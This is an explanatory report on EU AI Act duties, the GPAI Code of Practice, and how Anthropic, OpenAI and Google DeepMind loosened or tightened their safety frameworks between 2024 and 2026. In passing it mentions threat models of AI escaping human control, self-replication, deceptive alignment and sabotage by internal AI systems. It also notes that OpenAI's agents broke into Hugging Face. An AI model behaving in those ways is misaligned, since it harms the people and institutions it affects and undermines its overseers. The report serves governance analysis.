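# Binding EU rules and the weakening of voluntary AI safety frameworks

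## Safety frameworks and the EU rules that apply to them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it assesses severe risks from its models and what safeguards it will apply. These risks include help with building biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems acting outside human control. Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily and could rewrite them, and several loosened theirs between 2024 and 2026. Over the same period, the European Union introduced the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and a code of practice under which developers of the most capable models write a safety framework and show it to a regulator. Supporters of these rules argue that legal backing stops the loosening. Whether they are right depends on how much of a framework's content the law leaves to the company.

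### What a framework contains

Larkfield, an invented developer, might set a capability threshold for biological weapons in its safety framework. A model reaches the threshold if people with an undergraduate science degree do at least twice as well at planning the production of a known pathogen with the model as without it. In the evaluation, which Larkfield runs before every release, 40 volunteers attempt the task, 20 with the model and 20 with only a search engine, and outside biologists grade the plans. Two safeguards apply to any model past the threshold: a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and tighter control over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights need protection because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filter. Under the framework's decision rule, Larkfield will not release a model past the threshold until hired testers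 have tried for two weeks to get round the filter and failed.

If the next model makes the volunteers two and a half times as good, Larkfield has to switch on the filter and wait for the testers. It could have released the same model without the filter if it had first changed "twice" to "three times".

Real frameworks follow this pattern unevenly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the twelve that companies had published by the end of 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine have capability thresholds, eleven have measures against theft of the model weights, and all twelve have some safeguard on deployment. Nine have conditions for halting a release, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven state an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities. All twelve provide for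 their own revision, so a developer that edits its framework is doing something the framework already allowed.

The thresholds are also vaguer than Larkfield's. In the version that METR excerpted, Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Neither phrase contains a number, so people have to judge whether a test result counts as significant or meaningful, and the company's own staff make that judgment first. Elon Musk's xAI and the smaller developer Magic relied more heavily on benchmark scores.

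Each company has its own names for these levels. Anthropic had "Capability Thresholds", OpenAI had "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind had "Critical Capability Levels". The EU term is "systemic risk tier" (or "risk tier"), which means a level of model capability that the developer uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it needs.

### Where frameworks came from

METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that all three were published before the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. At the summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish their own frameworks.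 Four more companies joined later.

The promise was not legally binding, and not every company kept it. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six companies that had made the commitments but published no framework, including Mistral AI, the leading French developer. IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

A voluntary policy is a framework that a developer chooses to adopt. Some developers have since written a second document, called a compliance framework, to meet their legal duties, and they keep both.

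### The Act, the Code and the framework

EU law reaches these documents through three layers, and the layers differ a great deal in force.

The AI Act binds. It applies to every provider, meaning a company that develops a model (or has one developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company has its seat. For the most capable models the central provision is Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, reproduces in its online edition of the Act. Under Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers must do four things:

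- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The list does not include a safety framework, thresholds, risk tiers or conditions for halting a release. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, directly requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. In the EU, a provider must assess and mitigate the risks, and the duty to have a framework is set one level below that requirement.

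The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns safety frameworks. The Code is voluntary, but providers that sign it can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by adhering to it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers that do so get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance.

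However, the opening page of the safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission could in principle find that a company followed the Code but still did not comply with Article 55. A company that does not sign must demonstrate what Article 55 calls "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

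The Commission once had the power to make the Code more than voluntary. The original Article 56, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the detail of a law, and give it "general validity within the Union". How far that would have bound companies that had not signed is debatable. The question no longer matters much, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 removed the power, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under *Article 56* as amended, the Commission can still write common rules itself if the AI Office judges a code inadequate. The Code may also be temporary, because providers can rely on it only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Complying with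 such a standard would give providers a presumption of conformity, which following the Code does not.

The framework is the bottom layer. Signatories commit to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, implement it, keep it up to date and give the AI Office access to it. The Code lists what the document must cover, including risk tiers and the safeguards for each tier, but the provider writes the text. If Larkfield signed the Code, its "twice as well" figure would appear only in its own framework, not in the Act or the Code. The figure would still carry some legal weight, because signatories promise to carry out the measures in their frameworks, and a company that ignored its own figure would have trouble showing that it had kept to the Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a specimen of such a document for a hypothetical developer, with most of its content taken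 from the Code.

The duties that bind everyone are therefore very general, while the specific promises are in a framework that the company writes and revises. A developer that wants to loosen its framework would mostly be editing those promises. The Act and the Code may limit what it can write, so whether it can do so depends more on the detail of the Code than on the binding force of the Act.

### Which models the rules cover

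Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold changes as the technology advances.

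activeMind.legal's *Article 51* lists two ways a model can enter the category. The model can have high-impact capabilities, which appropriate tools and benchmarks are supposed to reveal. The Commission can also designate it as equivalent to such models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

Under the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs. This is a hundred times the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

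According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model is not among the most capable. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it tells the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the day the model met the threshold, so an unsuccessful challenge does not delay them. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's lighter paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk.

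It is uncertain how many companies the 10^25 FLOP threshold will cover. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter say, in a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. They also warned that the threshold might soon stop distinguishing frontier models from the rest, since estimates put hundreds of models above it within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or make it easier to contest. They designed the requirements for a handful of very large companies, and a regulator supervising hundreds of models would have less time to read each framework closely.

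The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, models that escape human control, harmful manipulation of people and threats to fundamental rights. This list is broader than those in some voluntary policies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but had no category for manipulation.

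### When the duties and powers began

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for a year. For that year, it promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that they did not defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI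 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Under *Article 111*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. When the safety chapter was finished in July 2025, its drafters gave three examples of models with systemic risk: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were already on the market, so the 2027 deadline applies to them. The extension probably makes little difference to frameworks, because a framework covers a company's models together, and each of these companies has released newer models that were subject to the duties from the start.

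### Who has signed

On 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the Code's first signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and several smaller European firms. Most of the 21 probably have no model with systemic risk, and the safety chapter does not currently apply to signatories without one.

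xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. It has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, but on safety frameworks it stands where the full signatories stand.

Meta is the most significant absence from the list. It refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared, seven have signed at least the safety chapter. The other five are Meta, the chipmaker NVIDIA, Magic, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

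Meta refused to sign the Code, but if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it has the same obligations under Article 55 as OpenAI. It must also persuade the Commission that its alternative means of compliance are adequate. Meta could offer its voluntary policy, the Frontier AI Framework, as part of that case. But it has not made the Code's commitments about what a framework must contain or how a company may change it, and Article 55 does not require it to keep a framework.

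## What counts as weakening a framework

A revision weakens a safety framework if it commits the developer to less than the old version did in the same circumstances. Frameworks are mostly conditional promises, so the two versions have to be compared for the same model, test results and state of the market.

Relaxing a rule counts as weakening even if the change is justified because the rule was stricter than the danger required. The definition also covers only what a company has promised, which can differ from what it does. Commitments matter most when a company would rather do less, but a company can also do more than it promised. In November 2026 Anthropic held back its next model for six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic's voluntary policy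 has no separate threshold for hacking, so the company seems to have done more than it had committed to.

### The forms it takes

A developer can weaken a framework in at least six ways, and Larkfield, the invented developer, could use any of them:

- It drops a commitment if it deletes the rule that outside testers get two weeks to attack the filter before a release.
- It raises a threshold if it changes "twice as well" to "three times as well". The safeguards stay as they were, but fewer models need them.
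- It removes a risk category if it stops testing for biological weapons, since no result can then trigger anything.
- It lowers a safeguard standard if the controls on the model weights have to stop only outside thieves, where they used to have to stop employees as well.
- It adds an exception if every rule stays in place but lapses once a rival releases a similar model without a filter.
- It turns a commitment into a goal if "will not release" becomes "aims not to release".

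Most real revisions combine several of these and also add something new. A new reporting duty and a lost safeguard cannot be measured in a common unit, so it is safer to classify each change separately than to compute a net result for the whole document.

### Clarifications and corrections

Developers often describe a change to a framework as a clarification. A genuine clarification can favour the developer, but it settles a point the old wording left open without changing any case that wording had already decided.

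Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, set the threshold for automated research at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers, or doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In its online revision log, Anthropic (2026) said that version 3.1 settled on the rate of improvement, and that this did not significantly change the policy. But according to a footnote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double progress, so models would probably reach the productivity threshold first. Since the old text had not clearly promised that threshold, the change still counts as a clarification, though one toward the looser reading.

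A correction removes a rule that works against its own purpose. One test is whether the developer would want the change even if compliance cost it nothing. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, extended the maximum gap between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter gap had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. This reason has some merit at any budget, although a company with more evaluators could perhaps have done both. Anthropic also disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late under the old rule. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic wanted better tests and how much it wanted an easier deadline.

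The same revision removed a safety margin. Under the first version, evaluations had to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) before a model reached a dangerous threshold. Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer. It argued that nobody could yet predict capabilities that precisely, and it replaced the number with "informal estimates". The old rule did require more precision than was scientifically possible, but it gave more reliable protection than an informal estimate does, so the change is an understandable weakening.

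### Announced and quiet changes

A change counts as announced if the developer's notice of the revision mentions it, and as quiet if readers can find it only by comparing the old and new versions. The labels apply to each change separately, because a developer can publicise a revision without mentioning every change in it.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is an example of weakening by widening an exception. Under the first version, the company could loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the second version applied the exception if another developer had passed, or would imminently pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.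 Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards while making the case to the US government for regulation. Anthropic's changelog describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0, and the wider exception is not among them.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 openly loosened other parts of the framework. In the first version, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help triggered stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 made this ability a "checkpoint", which triggers only further evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger provisionally and no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had set, needed the stricter safeguards. The revision also added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, so it both loosened and tightened the framework.

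In version 2.1 of its framework, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise about when it would define new evaluations. It grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for more dangerous models, and had promised to define the evaluations for each level by the time it had models at the level below, so that it would not meet a new danger without a test for it. Anthropic dropped the promise, saying that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, and committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new commitment is weaker because that review can happen later than the old rule required, but Anthropic announced the change and in the same revision added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

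OpenAI's revision of April 2025 removed a risk category. Its first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, one of which was persuasion, and OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" on any of them after safeguards. The new version no longer tracked persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and through investigations of misuse. It therefore did not abandon the subject, but it did abandon the only rule under which persuasion could have held up a release. (EU law has since brought manipulation back as a risk category for signatories of the Code.)

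The same revision added an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI announced this clause and was criticized for it. Anthropic had added a comparable clause six months earlier, which attracted less notice, perhaps because it was in a footnote. In both cases the company itself decides whether the exception applies. Whether a signatory of the Code may rely on such an exception is a separate legal question.

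Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, pointed out that the company also reduced its testing requirements without including the change in its list of revisions. The 2023 text called for tests on versions of a model given extra training to bring out dangerous abilities. The 2025 text required these tests only if OpenAI planned to release the model's weights.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed one footnote, which concerned the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic defines this standard partly by the attackers it has to stop. Before the change, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Afterwards it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so it no longer covered a skilled employee who stole the weights for private reasons.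 Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic lowered a safeguard standard, described the change as "minor", and gave its reasons in the changelog. It argued that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen because a trick defeats the filters than because someone steals the model. Few employees could steal a model, and the company thought they hardly affected the total risk. In automated research, its main worry was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which does not require theft. These arguments may be right, but protection against insiders would not have undermined the standard's purpose, so the change fails the test for a correction.

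Google DeepMind's revisions in 2025 mostly strengthened its framework. In February it added an approach to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model deliberately undermines human control, and recommended a security level for each of its capability thresholds. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments. But part of the February text was looser. Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. By spring 2025, all three companies that wrote the first frameworks had some clause that made their promises depend on competitors.

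### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public promise that the company would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund call this the pause commitment. Anthropic rewrote the entire policy on 24 February 2026, and the new version, 3.0, does not contain the commitment.

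The core of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a table with two sets of safeguards for each capability threshold. The first set is Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The second is recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic thinks would keep catastrophic risk low if every leading developer followed them. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

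Security is one example of this split. The research organisation RAND has a scale of security levels for model weights, on which level 4 would protect against theft by state-level attackers. Under the old policy, Anthropic had committed to level 4 for its more dangerous future models. Version 3.0 lists it only among the recommendations. Anthropic's own plan for a model that dramatically speeds up research includes "moonshot" security projects that aim for the same protection, but Anthropic doesn't promise to achieve it.

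Version 3.0 also replaced two thresholds for automated research with one. A model crossed the lower of the old thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, dramatic acceleration of AI progress, in a revised form. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the lower threshold was removed, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. However, Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every clearly stronger model, and its new reports cover much of what an affirmative case would have.

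Anthropic also changed its list of risks. It added sabotage by AI systems and separated known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones. It removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with a reference to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals, but suggest that Anthropic may no longer consider these risks likely to be catastrophic. Removing cyber operations was a smaller change, because they had only been a capability under "active assessment", never a full category. The omission seemed more significant by August, when Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), called it "odd, even now" to leave cyber risks out of the core threat models.

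In exchange, Anthropic took on several new duties:

- It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and some internal ones, and explains why the company believes the benefits justify the risks.
- It maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with progress reports. Anthropic describes the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".
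- Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.
- An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information.
- It will delay a model past that threshold if it has clear evidence of a lead over its competitors, or if it falls short of safeguards that all relevant competitors have demonstrably adopted.

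The legal duties of the company are in a separate compliance framework, which version 3.0 did not replace.

Anthropic published the new text with an explanation, and the policy's introduction describes the move away from unconditional commitments. But the official announcement does not include the word "pause" or mention the removal of nuclear and radiological risks. Readers had to go to a personal post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, to find the move away from pausing described as the biggest change. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences and a link, and Anthropic's page offers a marked-up comparison for each later version but not for this one.

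### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, since the total risk from AI depends on all the leading developers. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

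In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said it was harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but this evidence was too weak to do so. The higher safeguards might also be impossible for any single company to implement. RAND describes the top level of its scale as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its later safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

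Karnofsky also argued that the old rules gave a company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would mean very expensive safeguards or a halt. If the company didn't declare it, the public would get a misleading picture.

Williams and Freund take the objections seriously, and their first reaction was negative. They think the loss of the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning, because Anthropic would have had to give something up to make it. A report that finds the risk too high and then justifies the release will not get the same attention. Other companies had copied Anthropic's first policy, and they may now weaken their commitments as Anthropic did, without adding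 the transparency that it added.

They also argue that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on what competitors do, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before any release above a certain capability level. This seems a strong point, because the collective action problem explains why a company would not stop alone, but not why it would leave out commitments that burden it little.

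In the policy's defence, the two authors find that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, a point much of the criticism passed over. Anthropic committed to keep its ASL-3 protections, including filters, access controls and security measures, or to replace them with equally robust ones, regardless of what others do. The weakening concerns safeguards for future models. The two authors are mildly favourable overall, because they consider an honest statement of limits better than a promise the company would not keep.

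They also point to the old exception for competitors' conduct, which made every earlier commitment conditional in principle. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes the same defence and adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy. But he admits it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic did not correct that impression, and some readers trusted its promises less afterwards.

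Version 3.0 weakens Anthropic's commitments for future models, even after full allowance for the exception in the old policy. Both versions are conditional, but they differ in what happens when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing. The old policy required strong safeguards unless Anthropic made the case for an exception. The new one requires them only if Anthropic has strong evidence that its competitors have them, or clear evidence that it is ahead. Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell which scenario applies. In those cases it can now proceed, whereas the old policy required it to wait.

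### Since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as current.

Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic may pause development whenever it sees fit. Anthropic could already do so, and the statement does not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers.

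Version 3.3 made the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons stricter in one respect and looser in another. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new wording is stricter in that it covers damage comparable to COVID-19. But the model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world, and that is a much higher bar than significant help. Anthropic summarized the change by saying the threshold would "better track the threat model of concern", wording that doesn't reveal that part of the definition had become looser.

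Version 3.4 narrowed the automated research threshold again. It now excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress decline enough that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic also reduced the number of employees who must receive the full Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. But it added a requirement to disclose each time it removes something from the public version.

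The new duties have produced results that outsiders can check. Anthropic aimed to be as good at finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical filters as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The Risk Reports, which were meant to make up for the lost pause commitment, have done less well. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. However, Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, which allowed an outside body to publish the disagreement.

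In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its automated research threshold, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, slightly below the factor of 2 that the policy requires.

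Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent threshold called for security against state-level theft, and Anthropic would have had to meet that standard, stop, or invoke its exception. Under version 3.4, it must do security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, assess alignment, improve internal testing of its filters, and produce externally reviewed reports on all of these. The state-level standard remains a recommendation. Anthropic has therefore committed to less in roughly the same circumstances. This also gives some support to Karnofsky's point about incentives, since Anthropic declared the threshold met based on forecasts when it could have waited for firmer data. A company facing a possible halt might well have waited. One case cannot show whether the lighter requirements led Anthropic to declare the threshold met when it did.

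Williams and Freund also complained that a company so worried about collective action should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has since moved in that direction with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei rejects a general pause but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That statement resembles the old commitment, but it appears in an essay and gives no threshold for stopping.

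OpenAI is also changing its framework. In August 2026, shortly after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was working on a new version of its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards. The new version could be stronger or weaker than the current one. Comparing what each would require for a model like Astra will show which it is.

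Several of these revisions came when a threshold was about to apply. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it, and removed a research threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out having reached it. Companies may be avoiding the burden of their own rules, or they may examine a rule closely, and find its faults, only when they have to apply it. Both explanations fit the dates and imply that a voluntary commitment is most likely to change just before it takes effect.

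The table lists the main changes one by one. "Announced" means that the developer's own notice of the revision named the change.

| Revision | Change | Form | Direction | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months, formerly three | Lower standard, partly a correction | Looser | Yes |
| | Sixfold buffer replaced by informal estimates | Lower standard | Looser | Yes |
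| | Self-replication becomes a checkpoint | Commitment dropped | Looser | Yes |
| | Wider clause on competitors | Exception | Looser | No |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Deceptive alignment added | New category | Stricter | Yes |
| | Adoption may depend on other developers | Exception | Looser | In the framework's own text |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's evaluations in advance | Commitment dropped | Looser | Yes |
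| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion no longer tracked | Category removed | Looser | Yes |
| | Clause on competitors | Exception | Looser | Yes |
| | Fewer tests on specially trained versions | Lower standard | Looser | No |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders left out of ASL-3 security | Lower standard | Looser | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added | New category | Stricter | Yes |
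| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Pause commitment removed | Commitment dropped | Looser | In substance, without the word |
| | State-level security becomes a recommendation | Commitment turned into a goal | Looser | In general terms |
| | Entry-level research threshold removed | Higher threshold | Looser | No |
| | Nuclear and radiological risks removed | Category removed | Looser | No |
| | Risk Reports and Roadmap | New duties | Stricter | Yes |
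| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Meaning of doubled progress settled | Clarification | Looser reading chosen | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request external review | New oversight power | Stricter | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Novel weapons threshold rewritten | Changed threshold | Mixed | Yes, without the direction |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Automated research threshold narrowed | Higher threshold, partly a clarification | Looser | Yes |
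| | Full reports go to fewer employees | Lower standard | Looser | Yes |
| | Redactions must be disclosed | New duty | Stricter | Yes |

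## The argument that binding rules stop the weakening

Every company in that table revised its framework on its own authority. Supporters of the EU rules argue that a company legally required to have a framework and show it to a regulator can no longer rewrite it as it likes. The Code's best-known supporters each make part of this argument, but most of them make weaker claims than this summary.

### What supporters of the Code claim

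In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" and hoped it would be a starting point for global standards. They did not claim it would stop companies from loosening their frameworks. Most of the statement lists what the Commission still had to do, such as reviewing the Code about every two years, expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and setting up a team to follow developments at the frontier. The drafters evidently thought the text would also need a capable regulator.

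Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, comes closer to the full argument. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), he describes risk tiers as a pre-commitment, because companies must decide which capabilities they would not accept before a release is near. This would address the habit of changing a rule just before it applies. But deciding in advance helps only if companies can't change their decision later, and Papadatos does not claim that the Code stops them from doing so. He calls the Code a "regulatory floor" for future policies to build on, and admits that companies still choose their own risk levels and decide which risks are acceptable. He would like regulators to set explicit limits eventually, as US aviation rules do by allowing less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours.

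Siméon Campos, whose organisation SaferAI rates companies' safety frameworks, made the most detailed case. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) argued that the Code is hard to game because its detailed measures all serve broader commitments, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level. A company that redefined one measure to make it easy to satisfy would still have to meet the broader commitment. Campos also expected the AI Office to update what counts as a "state-of-the-art" framework from time to time, so that the requirements would keep up with technological changes.

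Campos discussed one real case of weakening, Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to narrow the group of insiders its ASL-3 security had to stop. He suspected that Anthropic had found this protection harder to build than it expected, though he thought changing the commitment was better than breaking it. He interpreted the Code as setting a security goal that includes insiders. If he is right, a signatory could still edit its footnote, but it would have to protect against insiders.

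Even so, Campos was more hopeful that the Code would improve the best companies' practices than that it would bring the worst up to standard. He expected the worst to do the minimum they could get away with, and thought the EU alone would struggle to make them do more. Company representatives had also told him that they gave the Code much higher priority than voluntary promises such as the Seoul commitments. This is some evidence that legal backing changes behaviour, but it comes from private conversations a year before the Commission could fine anyone.

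When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it welcomed mandatory frameworks as a "baseline" for the industry and defended flexibility and its own record of revisions. It cited the ASL-3 change that Campos criticised as an example of a useful refinement. Anthropic therefore supported the Code on the understanding that companies would keep making such revisions.

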